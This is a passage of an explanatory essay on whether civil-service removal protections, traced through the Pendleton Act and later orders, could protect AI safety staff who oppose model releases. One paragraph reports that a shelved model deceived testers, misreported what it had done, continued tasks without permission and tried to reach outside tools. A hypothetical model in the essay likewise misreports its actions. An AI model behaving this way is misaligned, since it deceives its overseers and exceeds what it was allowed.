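# Would civil service removal protections shield AI safety staff who dissent from release decisions?

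## Safety staff, release decisions and the power to dismiss

Safety staff are employees of an artificial intelligence (AI) developer who test its models, assess their risks or advise on whether they are safe to release. Their advice can delay or stop a product, and the company they advise can dismiss them. In the United States, employers can by default dismiss most private-sector employees at any time, and few laws make an exception for someone who argued against a product launch.

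The Pendleton Act of 1883 addressed part of a related problem in the federal workforce by making it unlawful to dismiss or demote officials for refusing to pay or serve a political party. Whether a similar rule could protect AI safety staff and be enforced depends on how developers decide to release a model and on what the law already lets them do to employees who object.

### How a developer decides to release a model

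A release decision is a developer's decision to make a model or feature available, whether or not to the public. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, treats research, internal deployment and external deployment as separate stages, so staff may have several decisions to dissent from for a single model.

OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, describes its process in two main documents. Its *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025 version) covers the risks the company regards as most severe. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) explains how the company meets its legal duties in California and the European Union. OpenAI (2026) called the *Preparedness Framework* the foundation of its approach when it announced the later document.

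The process starts with automated tests of whether a model may have reached a dangerous level of ability in biology and chemistry, in cybersecurity, or in improving AI itself. OpenAI sets in advance the scores that would suggest such a level. The tests for biological weapons follow the stages of an attack, from forming the idea to releasing the agent. When the automated results need checking, specialists do further tests, such as trying to get harmful help from the model or running laboratory studies. Staff compile the results in a Capabilities Report. If a model crosses a threshold, a Safeguards Report then describes the ways severe harm could occur, how well each safeguard works and how much risk would remain.

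Both reports go to OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group. According to the company's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the group assesses the remaining risk and advises leadership on whether the model is safe enough to deploy. It can recommend release, ask for more testing, or find the safeguards too weak and propose better ones. Leadership makes the final decision. Anthropic divided these roles similarly in the October 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which left the final decision to the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer.

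Almost every step leaves room for argument. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, the finding that a model has crossed a threshold rests on "holistic judgment" as well as on scores, and the advisory group commits to keeping its recommendations as "targeted and non-disruptive as possible". OpenAI may also relax its safeguards if a rival has released a comparably dangerous system without them, provided it acknowledges the change publicly, stays more protective than the rival and does not meaningfully add to the overall risk. Two competent people could read the same reports and disagree about any of this, and whole companies do disagree. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), OpenAI paused some of its model work over safety concerns in August 2026, days after Anthropic had insisted that its own measures were solid enough that it did not need to slow down. Both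 companies were preparing to sell shares to the public at the time.

Safety staff's findings can also delay training and require more computing power. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in one kind of training for its latest models, a hold on its largest planned run, and monitoring that used roughly 20% as much computing power as the activity it covered. One reason for these measures was early evidence that a coming model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level of cybersecurity risk. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that rating two weeks later. Under the company's framework, a Critical rating calls for safeguards during development as well as before release.

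### Where dissent goes

An OpenAI employee who disagrees with a release can raise the disagreement in several ways. The company commits to documenting the reports that reach the Safety Advisory Group, along with the group's decision and reasoning. Employees may request a summary of the test results and the recommendation, within limits for sensitive information. Under a separate Raising Concerns Policy, they can complain that the company has broken its framework or applied it badly. The *Frontier Governance Framework* adds a written justification for accepting any remaining risk, including the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would fail. It also lists escalation by employees as one way the company may learn of a safety incident.

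Since November 2026, outside organisations have also evaluated OpenAI's models and safeguards from inside the company. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four (Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce), which work under protocols that cover dispute resolution and discussions with employees.

These channels create records that matter a good deal if a dismissal is disputed, but they do not give the employee a vote. *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, an older post on the forum LessWrong, illustrates the distinction with the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart after launch in 1986. The post notes that the engineers could advise against the launch but not veto it, and that the people who decided were under political pressure. It proposes that several groups should each have to approve a risky deployment, but concedes that a company can easily ignore such an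 arrangement if it is not committed to it.

OpenAI has since moved some way towards vetoes, though over training and mostly for senior people. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue a frontier training run. According to *OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则* (2026), a report on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, the guidelines would have several senior leaders, including the head of safety, review the safety argument, and any of them could veto the run. More junior staff have a narrower power to halt work. When OpenAI's monitoring system raises its highest alert, the safety, security and research teams have 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false. If they cannot, the company expects them to pause the activity.

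Companies sometimes act on safety staff's concerns. On 28 September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026) attributed the decision to concerns that researchers had raised during internal testing. The News International's *OpenAI cancels new AI model after troubling behaviour in safety tests* (2026), drawing on the Wall Street Journal, reported that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes misreported what it had or had not done. It also reported that the model carried on with tasks without asking permission and sometimes tried to reach outside tools or services when that could be unsafe. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said publicly that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model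 After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*).

So safety staff can stop a flagship product at a leading developer without special job protection, at least when the leadership accepts their findings. Removal protection is meant for cases where the leadership rejects a finding and still employs the person who made it.

### At-will employment and the Constitution

Under at-will employment, the default rule in the United States, an employer may dismiss a worker at any time, without explanation, for any reason the law does not forbid. California, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters, has the rule in its Labor Code. Montana is the only state that generally requires good cause after a probationary period. In other states, the limits come from contracts and from specific exceptions made by statute, such as laws against discrimination, or by courts. In *Tameny v. Atlantic Richfield* (1980),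 the California Supreme Court allowed a claim by a man who alleged that his employer had fired him for refusing to join a price-fixing scheme. That exception helps employees whose company has told them to break the law, but releasing a model against the advice of the people who tested it may well be legal.

Public employees have more protection than private ones because the Constitution restrains the government as an employer. The First Amendment gives them some protection when they speak as citizens on public matters. Where a statute allows dismissal only for cause, due process entitles the employee to notice and a chance to respond before losing the job, as the Supreme Court held in *Cleveland Board of Education v. Loudermill* (1985).

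None of this binds a private company, however large or important. Public funding alone does not change that. In *Rendell-Baker v. Kohn* (1982), the Supreme Court held that a private school funded almost entirely with public money was not acting as the state when it dismissed outspoken staff. An AI developer with government contracts is in much the same position, so its safety staff have only the rights that a statute or contract gives them.

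### The ladder of removal protections

A removal protection is any rule that limits when, why or how an employer may dismiss or demote a person. Five such protections, roughly from weakest to strongest, are a forbidden-motive rule, written reasons, just cause, an independent tribunal and reinstatement. An invented case shows what each would change. A researcher tests a new model, finds that it misreports its own actions, and advises against release. The leadership releases it anyway, and three weeks later her manager dismisses her for "poor judgement".

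With no protection at all she has no claim. The manager did not even need to give a reason.

A forbidden-motive rule, such as the Pendleton Act's, bars dismissal for one named reason and leaves every other reason open. Suppose the law forbids dismissing safety staff for advising against a release. The researcher would then have a claim, but the company could reply that her advice had nothing to do with her dismissal, and she would have to show that its stated reason, "poor judgement", was a pretext hiding the real one. The three-week timing is suggestive, but good performance reviews up to the date of her report would help her more, as would a message in which her manager complained about the delay. Most such evidence is on the company's own servers, so she might have trouble getting it.

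If the company must also give written reasons when it dismisses her, it has to commit to an explanation, though the reasons need not be good ones. If it cites her advice on the model, it comes close to admitting the forbidden motive. If it cites a botched experiment in the spring, she can check that claim, and the company will find it awkward to give a new explanation a year later.

Under a just-cause rule, the employer must have a good reason for the dismissal and usually has to prove it, so the researcher no longer needs to prove her manager's motive. The company would have to say what the poor judgement was, and a decision-maker would normally ask whether it had warned her and whether it had treated colleagues the same way for similar mistakes.

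How much the just-cause rule protects staff then depends largely on who that decision-maker is. If it is the company's own personnel department, the rule may add little more than a second approval of the dismissal. An independent tribunal can demand the test results and messages and question the manager, but it would also have to understand technical evidence that the developer regards as secret, and do so soon enough for its ruling to matter.

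If a company only has to compensate an employee it wrongly dismissed, it can pay to remove a critic, and a developer with billions in revenue can easily afford to. An order to give her the job back removes that option. The order does less if it comes after two years, when the model she objected to has several successors and her former team has learned what happened to her.

Real laws do not add these protections in a fixed order. Many anti-retaliation laws, which protect people who make a defined kind of report, forbid dismissal for a particular motive and provide a tribunal and reinstatement, but never require just cause. A union contract may start with a just cause requirement and send disputes to an arbitrator. Each arrangement still leaves an enforcement gap, the difference between what it forbids and what a dismissed person can prove, get a ruling on and have remedied.

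### Disagreeing, refusing and disclosing

The hypothetical researcher only gave advice. She could also have refused to approve the release, or taken her findings to a regulator or a newspaper, and the law treats these acts differently. The Challenger case involved advice, refusal and disclosure. Engineers at Morton Thiokol, which built the shuttle's booster rockets, argued against launching in the cold. Allan McDonald, the company's senior representative at the launch site, refused to sign the launch recommendation, and a superior signed it instead. McDonald later told the presidential commission what had happened. Thiokol demoted him, then restored him after members of Congress threatened its contracts.

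Disagreement inside the company is the most common of these acts and often the least protected, because a researcher who thinks a lawful release is unwise is not reporting a violation. A refusal to sign looks like insubordination to an employer, and the law mostly excuses it when signing would have broken the law or certified something false. Where safety staff only make recommendations, a refusal may have no formal effect because the release does not need their signature.

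Disclosure to outsiders has the most legal protection, provided that the right kind of information goes to the right recipient. It also exposes the employee to claims about trade secrets and confidentiality, and it lets the company describe a dismissal as a response to leaking. When OpenAI dismissed the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner in 2024, it cited a leak, while he pointed to a security memo he had sent to the board. The case may support both accounts.

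### When dissent is the job

The Pendleton Act's rule protected a customs clerk who refused to give money to a political party, and his refusal had no bearing on how well he did his job. A rule for safety staff would lack that advantage, because a researcher's advice against release is her work, and her employer has a legitimate interest in whether it is good. The employer could cite "poor judgement" to dismiss her for bad advice, or to hide that it was punishing her for unwelcome advice.

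The Supreme Court faced the same difficulty in government employment in *Garcetti v. Ceballos* (2006). A deputy prosecutor had written a memo questioning the affidavit behind a search warrant, and claimed that his superiors then retaliated against him. The Court held that the First Amendment does not protect statements that public employees make as part of their official duties, in part because employers need to evaluate the work they commission. Even if Congress extended public employees' speech rights to employees of AI developers, those rights would probably not cover a risk report written as part of the job.

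The outcome of a release also doesn't reliably show who was right. Suppose the researcher put the chance of a serious incident at one in ten and was exactly correct. Nine in ten such releases would go ahead without a serious incident, and after each of them a manager could cite that as evidence that she had exaggerated. Some safety staff do exaggerate or test carelessly, and false alarms use up a developer's time and computing power. A rule that forbade any penalty for advice would protect them too, but if the rule let the employer judge the quality of the advice, staff could still be dismissed in the way the researcher was.

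## The Pendleton Act of 1883 and its enforcement to 1897

In the nineteenth-century United States, the party that won the presidency also controlled most federal jobs. Critics called this the spoils system. Andrew Jackson made it general practice after 1829, and both major parties continued it. Abraham Lincoln removed 1,457 of 1,639 officials when he took office, according to *Chester Arthur's Ghost* (Gaughan, 2020), a history of the Pendleton Act as a campaign finance law.

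The jobs also funded the parties. From the 1830s the party in power demanded political assessments, usually a share of each officeholder's salary. Johnson and Libecap (1994), in *Replacing Political Patronage with Merit*, put the share at 2 to 10%. The party sent each worker a letter with a return envelope and kept track of who paid, and workers who did not pay lost their posts. In 1878 the Republican congressional committee raised $106,000 for campaigns, $80,000 of it from federal employees. One clerk might get separate demands from the national, state, county and local committees.

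A clerk's refusal to pay was therefore easy to identify. He had paid or he had not, and the party had a list.

### Attempts before 1883

Congress let President Ulysses Grant set up a Civil Service Commission in 1871. George William Curtis, a magazine editor who became the best-known advocate of reform, was its first chairman. The commission drew up competitive examinations, and Grant tried them at the New York custom house and post office, where scandals had embarrassed him. The local party machine resisted. Congress stopped funding the commission in 1875, and it ceased to function.

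An 1876 law barred most executive employees from requesting, giving or receiving political contributions among themselves. Violators faced dismissal and a fine of up to $500. Members of Congress, who were not executive employees, could still collect contributions, as could party committees with no officials on them. The Supreme Court upheld the law in *Ex parte Curtis* (1882), the case of a Treasury employee convicted of taking money from colleagues. Chief Justice Morrison Waite reasoned that a request from someone in authority easily turns into a demand, and that an official with the power to dismiss may then treat a refusal as a breach of duty. The law was meant to prevent such requests, but it gave no remedy to a clerk who had already lost his job for refusing one.

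President Rutherford Hayes went further in June 1877, ordering federal officials to stay out of the management of parties and campaigns. He also declared that no one should levy assessments on them. Officials widely ignored the order. Chester Arthur, who ran the New York custom house as collector of customs, had gathered assessments for the Republicans. Later in 1877, Hayes nominated replacements for senior officials there, but the Senate rejected the nominees.

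On 2 July 1881 Charles Guiteau, who believed his campaign work had earned him a government post, shot President James Garfield. Garfield died in September, and Arthur, by then vice president, succeeded him. Reform leagues spread across the country, patronage became one of the main issues in the 1882 elections, and the Republicans lost the House of Representatives. Arthur signed the Pendleton Act on 16 January 1883, before the new Congress met.

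Johnson and Libecap think that the growth of government did more to bring about the Act than many Republicans' interest in protecting their appointees from the Democrats. Federal civilian employment roughly doubled between 1871 and 1881, to about 100,000, and presidents and members of Congress were spending much of their time on job seekers. They also took the blame when the mail went missing, while local party bosses kept most of the benefit of patronage. A politician who gave up patronage alone would lose the appointments to a rival, so a law that bound everyone suited them better. On this account the president had his own reasons to enforce the Act, which helps to explain why it survived. It also implies that enforcement would weaken whenever a president had more to gain from patronage.

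### What the Act forbids

The Act contains two protections against dismissal, which Congress designed differently (full text in the National Archives' *Pendleton Act (1883)*).

The broader protection is in Section 2, which lists eight principles that the civil service rules had to declare. Under the fifth, nobody in the public service owes a party money or political work because of his post, and he "will not be removed or otherwise prejudiced" for refusing either. But the rules had to declare these principles only "as nearly as the conditions of good administration will warrant", and they could make exceptions if the new Civil Service Commission explained them in its annual report. Congress attached no penalty to the fifth principle. If a postmaster dismissed a clerk for refusing to canvass voters, the clerk could only hope that the postmaster's superiors would intervene.

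The narrower protection is a criminal law. Section 13 forbids federal officers and employees to discharge, promote or "degrade" another employee, or to change his rank or pay, "for giving or withholding or neglecting to make any contribution" for a political purpose. It also forbids promising or threatening to do so. Under section 15 an offender faces a fine of up to $5,000, up to three years in prison, or both. The maximum fine was more than a civil service commissioner's annual salary at the time, which was $3,500.

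Section 13 covers only money and other things of value, so it would not help the clerk who refused to canvass. But it protects more employees, because it applies to those "mentioned in this act", and section 11 mentions the clerks and employees of every department, whether or not their posts were filled by examination.

The two protections are easily confused. Johnson and Libecap (1994), in *The Continuing Political Conflict over Control of Federal Employees*, quote the fifth principle but cite it as section 13, which makes a qualified instruction about rules look like a criminal ban. Popular summaries overstate the Act's protections further. The National Archives describes it as a law against firing or demoting covered employees "for political reasons", and an article on the history site Bunk says it made performance the basis for promotion and dismissal.

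The Pendleton Act dealt with removals only where an employee had refused to pay a political assessment or do partisan service, as the Senate committee that reported the bill explained in 1882. A Republican collector could dismiss a clerk solely for being a Democrat without violating the Act, as long as he had not asked the clerk for money or campaign work. He could also dismiss a clerk out of personal dislike or to make room for a nephew, although the nephew might then have to pass an examination. The committee wrote of tenure and removals in general, "It leaves both where it finds them."

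Congress had enacted a forbidden-motive rule but none of the stronger protections above it on the ladder. The Act required an official who dismissed someone to notify the Commission of the removal and its date, but not to give anyone a reason.

### Why the reformers left dismissal alone

Most of the leading reformers did not want civil servants to have tenure. The historian Paul Van Riper, whom Johnson and Libecap quote, found that the reformers consistently fought against "an overly absolute tenure" as undesirable and unnecessary. Many members of Congress also disliked the prospect of a permanent official class, and the old patronage jobs had always been temporary.

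Party bosses had customs clerks removed to give their posts to supporters. The reformers' main argument was that if the law required vacancies to go to the people with the best examination results, a boss could no longer choose who got the post, so he would have little reason to create the vacancy. Curtis said that if someone tended the front door (hiring) properly, the back door (removal) would take care of itself.

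Curtis accepted that some supervisors would still dismiss people out of passion or prejudice, but he thought this a smaller evil than requiring "a virtual trial at law" before the government could remove an incompetent clerk. Carl Schurz, who had promoted examinations as Hayes's Interior Secretary, made similar arguments. So did Dorman Eaton, the New York lawyer who drafted much of the Act. Eaton had written a book on the British civil service, where competitive examinations had reduced patronage even though the Crown could legally dismiss its servants at will. He saw Britain as evidence that a stable service did not depend on a legal right to keep one's job.

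The argument is good, but it holds only if an examination governs the vacancy, the appointing official cannot rig the result and, most importantly, the person who wants the dismissal also wants the job.

The reformers' assumption that fair hiring would remove the motive for dismissal fails for AI safety staff. A manager who dismisses a researcher for opposing a release has no particular need to give her job to someone else. He may want to stop her objections or discourage her colleagues from raising their own, and dismissing her does both, however fairly the company chooses her successor. The reformers had reduced the incentive to dismiss people in order to fill their jobs, but their argument did not cover dismissal as punishment.

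### How far the examinations reached

The classified service consisted of the posts subject to examinations and civil service rules. The Act at first covered only clerks in the Washington departments and in custom houses and post offices with at least 50 employees, but it let the president add more posts by order. The figures below come from Johnson and Libecap.

| Date | Classified posts | Federal civilian posts | Share |
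|---|---|---|---|
| 1884, posts covered by the Act itself | 13,924 | 131,208 | 11% |
| March 1889 | 27,330 | 159,936 | 17% |
| March 1893 | 37,865 | 176,000 | 22% |
| March 1897 | 87,044 | 192,000 | 45% |

Much of the increase came from executive orders, including Grover Cleveland's, which added more than 42,000 posts in his second term. But the government was also growing, so the parties had more jobs to hand out after 18 years of reform than before it. Government Executive's *That Time Reformers Took on Cronyism, Nepotism and Alcoholism* (2022) puts the number of patronage posts at 118,000 when the Act began and 150,000 in 1901.

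A president could remove positions that he or a predecessor had added to the classified service. William McKinley removed 9,185 of Cleveland's additions. In 1886 Senator Zebulon Vance of North Carolina proposed repealing the whole Act, arguing that the Republicans had passed it to keep their friends in office. The Senate rejected the proposal 33 to 6, with 37 senators abstaining. Cleveland's own Democratic party was pressing him for jobs, but he promised the reformers that he would not remove Republicans from classified posts, a promise the Act did not require.

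Outside the classified service, little had changed. Cleveland's administration removed, suspended or obtained the resignations of 43,087 fourth-class postmasters, who ran the smallest post offices. When the Republicans returned to power in 1889, they did the same to Democratic postmasters.

Abhay Aneja and Guo Xu's *Strengthening State Capacity* (2024) compares city post offices before and after they came under the Act's examination rules, which were extended gradually. Reformed offices made fewer delivery errors and became more productive. The gains were largest in election years, when the reform reduced the turnover that usually came with a change of party. Even employees hired before the examinations began improved, which suggests that protection from political turnover helped in itself, apart from any effect of hiring better candidates.

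Diana Moreira and Santiago Pérez, in *Civil Service Exams and Organizational Performance* (2024), studied the custom houses, where the 50-employee threshold separated reformed districts from the rest. They too found lower turnover in the posts covered by the exams, along with employees from more professional backgrounds. But the reformed districts did not collect revenue more cost-effectively. One reason seems to be that officials got around the exams by hiring more people into exempt posts.

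Both studies support Curtis's argument, since controlling who could fill a vacancy reduced the number of vacancies even without a just-cause rule. However, average turnover is little guide to whether a supervisor could still dismiss a particular employee. Ten such dismissals in a large office would barely change the turnover rate, but they might be enough to keep everyone else quiet.

The findings on exempt posts are also relevant to a rule protecting staff at AI developers. If the law protected only employees with "safety" in their job descriptions, a company could have contractors or general engineers do the testing. Even a company with no hostility to dissent could do this, because unprotected staff are easier to manage.

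### Enforcing a ban on one motive

If a customs clerk in 1885 refused to pay his political assessment and lost his job a month later, he could complain to the Civil Service Commission, which could investigate and publish a report. The Act gave the commission no power to reinstate him, award him back pay or punish the collector. The president appointed the three commissioners with the Senate's consent and could remove any of them.

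The clerk's other recourse was criminal law. A federal prosecutor had to take the case against a fellow official, and a jury had to be sure beyond reasonable doubt that the collector had dismissed him because of the unpaid contribution. A collector who had said nothing incriminating could cite the clerk's handwriting or punctuality as the reason. Even if the jury convicted, the fine went to the government and the clerk was still out of work.

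Officials were easier to prosecute for asking for money, because a solicitation leaves a witness and often a letter. Theodore Roosevelt, the future president, served on the Commission from 1889 to 1895. In *Says It Is Vicious*, an interview in the Ann Arbor Argus, he reported two convictions after the last presidential campaign, of a postmaster in Ohio and a deputy revenue officer in Kentucky. He said the Commission had nearly ended soliciting in government buildings, but he feared that a recent opinion from the attorney general, which allowed solicitation there by letter, would undo nine-tenths of the law's benefit. He also gave several examples of long-serving, efficient employees whom officials had got rid of by "indirect methods".

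The interview shows how dependent the Commission was. Until that year it had borrowed its clerks from the departments it was supposed to watch, and it had only just obtained funds for its own. Congress could also cut off its money, as it had done to Grant's commission. In April 1890 the House debated a motion to strike out the appropriation, and McKinley, then a congressman, and other leading Republicans opposed the motion, according to the Pittsburg Dispatch's *Standing by Principles*. Roosevelt later recalled that when money ran short, the Commission fought back crudely by not holding examinations in the districts of members who had voted against it, and their constituents complained.

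Reinstatement was also political. Roosevelt used the interview to attack a bill that would have reinstated Democratic railway mail clerks whom the Republicans had dismissed in 1889, shortly before their posts came under the civil service rules. He thought every new administration would pass a similar bill for its own supporters. Congress could reinstate only a whole group or nobody, because no tribunal existed to review individual cases.

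### "For cause"

James Clarkson of Iowa handled Post Office appointments for President Benjamin Harrison from March 1889 and began replacing Democratic postmasters. Hirshson, in *James S. Clarkson and the Civil Service Reformers, 1889-1893*, counts 32,335 new fourth-class postmasters in 18 months. The president appointed the 2,617 postmasters at larger offices, and all but 400 of them were replaced in the same period.

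Clarkson openly defended the spoils system. He told audiences that Republicans would run a Republican administration better than Democrats could, and he boasted of how many postmasters he had replaced. Yet when the National Civil Service Reform League investigated, he told a reporter that President Harrison had made no removals "except for cause". He listed the causes as delinquency, inefficiency and breaches of the law, and said Harrison had refused to make any partisan changes.

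The very large number of removals showed that the stated reason for them was a pretext. The magazine *The Nation* calculated that Clarkson was removing a postmaster every three minutes of the working day, so he could not have known anything about the merits of each case. The League's investigators found that the administration replaced nearly 64% of the presidential postmasters in its first year, and that about a third of those removals involved illegal coercion for party purposes.

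These postmasters were outside the classified service, and the Act did not protect anyone from dismissal for being a Democrat. But Clarkson's claims help explain which violations of a forbidden-motive rule can be detected. If an official dismisses thousands of people who share one trait, the pattern is strong evidence of his reason. An employee dismissed alone has no such pattern to point to and needs other evidence of the motive, which the Pendleton Act gave a dismissed clerk no way to demand.

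The parties did eventually stop relying on assessments. In *Cyclical Misalignment*, Gaughan (2026) gives much of the credit to the Act and Arthur's support for its enforcement, but argues that corporations and rich donors replaced the lost money. Gaughan labels the whole period from 1883 to 1974 the "nominally regulated era" of campaign finance. The parties were already looking for other money, because campaigns were starting to need more than officeholders could pay. Presidential campaign spending rose from about $1.5 million in 1880 to $2.7 million in 1884 and over $4 million in 1892, according to figures that Johnson and Libecap collected. So the ban may have succeeded partly because the parties' motive for collecting assessments was weakening. An AI developer's interest in releasing its models on time shows no sign of weakening in the same way.

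### Hamilton Shidy and the Milwaukee post office

The early case of Hamilton Shidy resembles a safety researcher's more closely than any refusal to pay a political assessment does. Shidy worked at the Milwaukee post office and served on its local board of examiners, which marked the examinations for jobs there. Under the Act, members of such boards were federal employees living in the area, so an examiner could owe his regular job to the postmaster whose appointments he was supposed to check for fairness.

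George Paul, the Milwaukee postmaster, had taken advantage of this by having the exam results rearranged until the people he wanted came out on top. When Roosevelt and his fellow commissioners came to investigate in June 1889, Shidy told them how the scheme worked and admitted his own part in it. Roosevelt promised to protect him, but Paul dismissed him.

Nothing in the Act made that dismissal unlawful, because Shidy had not refused a political contribution or service. He had given evidence to the body that Congress had created to collect it, but Congress had not thought to protect witnesses. Shidy had also confessed to falsifying examination results, which made him useful as a witness but gave Paul a respectable reason to dismiss him. Section 5 made such falsification a crime when an examiner did it wilfully and corruptly.

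The Commission recommended Paul's removal, as the Belleville Democrat reported that July. Postmaster General John Wanamaker tried to protect him, according to the Theodore Roosevelt Presidential Library's *U.S. Civil Service Commission*, but Paul left the post office later that year. The library treats this as a victory that established the Commission's power to enforce the merit system against powerful officials, but acknowledges that the Commission could not force anyone to comply if the president and his cabinet refused to act. The second point mattered more for Shidy, because exposing Paul did not get him his job back.

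Roosevelt instead kept his promise by helping Shidy get a job in the Census Office, which was outside the classified service and could hire more or less whom it liked. This was a patronage job, although Roosevelt was a leading opponent of patronage. In 1890 a House committee investigated the Commission, and Roosevelt's critics demanded to know why he had recommended a man who admitted tampering with official records. The committee cleared Roosevelt, but the inquiry embarrassed him for having protected a witness.

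Safety staff can easily end up in Shidy's position. They check decisions for their own employers, and a researcher who signed earlier reports under pressure may have to admit doing so when she speaks to a regulator. If the law protects only her advice against a release, the company can dismiss her for the disclosure or for the earlier reports. Colleagues who could confirm her account face the same risk. A rule that covers dissent would also need to cover giving evidence about it, and to define how far a person's own part in a bad process can count against her.

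Roosevelt saw the Act's weakness at first hand in Shidy's case, but he did not become a supporter of tenure. More than 20 years later, in *Letter from Theodore Roosevelt to William Dudley Foulke*, Roosevelt (1915) still wanted a civil service commission to have only a narrow say in removals, and warned of the mischief that came from limiting the power to remove heads of departments. He continued to worry more about officials whom nobody could dismiss than about the weakness he had seen.

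### The courts decline to intervene

A dismissed employee might still have gone to court, but two Supreme Court decisions at the end of the century showed that he could expect little help there.

In *White v. Berry* (1898), a gauger, who measured spirits for the tax service at a West Virginia distillery, asked a federal court to stop the local collector from removing him for what he alleged were political reasons. The lower court granted the injunction, but the Supreme Court reversed it, holding that courts of equity, which issue injunctions, had no jurisdiction over the appointment and removal of public officers, even when a removal was wrongful. The Court did not decide whether the collector had broken the civil service rules.

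*Keim v. United States* (1900) concerned a veteran whom the Interior Department had dismissed from a clerk's post for inefficiency. He sued for his lost salary, arguing that he had been efficient. The Court held that judging a clerk's efficiency was a matter for the department. Unless Congress had specifically provided otherwise, courts would neither reinstate him nor award him the lost salary. The Pendleton Act's ban on punishing people for refusing to give money or service to a political party did not help him, because the department had given a different reason for dismissing him.

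*Keim* shows that a rule against forbidden motives is hard to enforce when nobody outside the employer may examine the reason given. The court accepted "inefficiency" without further inquiry, and under the same approach a court would accept "poor judgement" as the reason for removing a researcher who advised against a release. The judges had good reason to defer, since they knew less about running a pension office than the people in charge of it, and judges would know even less about testing a frontier AI model.

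The Court was more willing to help employees once it had a specific rule to apply. Civil service rules had by then begun to require more than a lawful motive for removal, notably after McKinley's order of July 1897, which required just cause and written charges. In *United States v. Wickersham* (1906), the U.S. Supreme Court held that such a rule covered stenographers in the offices of federal surveyors-general. A subordinate official could remove them only for just cause and on written charges, requirements a court could check without deciding for itself whether a stenographer was competent.

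## Railway mail clerks, gag orders and the law of 1912

McKinley's order of 27 July 1897 gave classified employees some of the protection the Pendleton Act had left out. Officials could remove them only "for just cause and upon written charges", and the accused had a right to full notice and a chance to defend themselves. The department also had to send the Civil Service Commission copies of the charges and the reply. At the time, McKinley's own party was pressing him to turn Cleveland's newly classified posts back into patronage. Johnson and Libecap argue that job security eased this kind of pressure, because a post an official cannot easily empty is less useful as a reward.

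The order was a president's instruction to his subordinates, and Congress had not enacted it. A federal court opinion on OpenJurist describes it as an administrative order by which the president regulated removals for himself. He could therefore amend it and decide whether to enforce it. Even in *Wickersham*, where the dismissed stenographer kept his right to his salary, the U.S. Supreme Court held only that the rule bound "at least" subordinate officers, leaving open whether it bound the head of a department.

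### Roosevelt narrows the rule

Theodore Roosevelt loosened McKinley's standard soon after becoming president in September 1901. The historian Sarah Milov describes the change in *Gags and Grievance* (2024), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. Under a 1902 order, a supervisor could dismiss a classified employee for almost any reason if he believed the removal would "promote the efficiency of the service". The employee had no right to a hearing before the Commission.

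Roosevelt's *Executive Order* (1905) went further. Once the president or a department head was satisfied that an employee was inefficient, the employee would be removed without a hearing, and the cause only had to be recorded and filed. The employee had no chance to correct that record before losing the job. According to *The Reign of Terror*, a history by the letter carriers' union (NALC), a 1906 order let department heads omit written reasons as well.

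The rule did little to restrain department heads, as a War Department clerk named Taylor found out. On 12 May 1902 a Washington newspaper printed an article under her name that attacked Roosevelt's conduct as commander in chief. The Secretary of War asked whether she had written it and gave her three days to reply. She admitted that she had, but objected that nobody had told her of any charge. He dismissed her on the grounds that the article was disrespectful and harmed the department's efficiency, and he denied that her political opinions played any part. Two courts refused to order him to take her back, and in *Taylor v. Taft* (1906) the U.S. Supreme Court held that it had no jurisdiction to review the case.

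While her suit was under way, Roosevelt complained to the Commission's president that civil service reformers were supporting her (*Letter from Theodore Roosevelt to John Robert Procter*, 1902). Roosevelt thought the suit was making it hard to remove "recalcitrant clerks". He was also angry about a recent leak of War Department documents.

### Miller and the Philadelphia carriers

Roosevelt did enforce the rules in other cases. In 1903 the International Brotherhood of Bookbinders expelled William Miller, assistant foreman of the bindery at the Government Printing Office. The office then dismissed him, and he complained to the Commission. Procter (1903) advised Roosevelt in *In re removal of W. A. Miller* that expulsion from a union was not sufficient grounds for dismissal and that Miller should return to his post.

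The Commission could not do that alone. Palmer (1903), who ran the printing office, asked the Secretary of Commerce and Labor and the president in *Letter from Francis Wayland Palmer to George B. Cortelyou* how to answer the Commission, which refused to recognise the removal. Roosevelt, in *Letter from Theodore Roosevelt to George B. Cortelyou*, decided that Miller would get his job back while an investigation continued, and wrote that the removal seemed to him illegal.

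In December of the same year the Commission found that officials at the Philadelphia post office had transferred three letter carriers for political reasons. Roosevelt (1903), in *Letter from Theodore Roosevelt to Clayton McMichael*, told the postmaster that the carriers would return to their old routes and that the office would now record its reasons for transfers in writing. He accepted that McMichael had approved the transfers at his subordinates' suggestion, without knowing about the political pressure. But McMichael had failed to answer relevant questions, according to the Theodore Roosevelt Center's *Report on Philadelphia post office investigation* (1903), and Roosevelt reminded him that the rules required answers. In December 1901 Roosevelt, who had seen Hamilton Shidy lose his job for giving evidence in Milwaukee, had made testifying to the Commission a duty of every federal employee.

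The Philadelphia case is also useful because nobody had lost a job. An employer can punish a safety researcher by moving her to a team that never sees an unreleased model, and a rule limited to dismissals would not cover that.

Both cases involved outside interference with the president's workforce, by a union in Miller's case and by local politicians in Philadelphia. By reinstating the employees, Roosevelt also restored his own authority over their managers. He had no such incentive when an employee complained about the administration itself.

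### The gag orders

Between 1895 and 1909, the Post Office and two presidents issued orders that restricted what federal employees could tell Congress and the public. Employees called them gag orders, and anyone who broke one risked dismissal.

| Date | Issued by | What it prohibited |
|---|---|---|
| 1895 | Postmaster General William Wilson | Postal employees visiting Washington to influence legislation, even on unpaid leave |
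| January 1902 | Roosevelt | Employees of all executive departments seeking higher pay or other legislation in their own interest, except through their department heads |
| August 1906 | Post Office Department | Railway mail clerks publicly criticising railroad officials or giving newspapers information about them |
| November 1909 | President William Howard Taft | Federal employees answering requests for information from Congress without their department head's authority |

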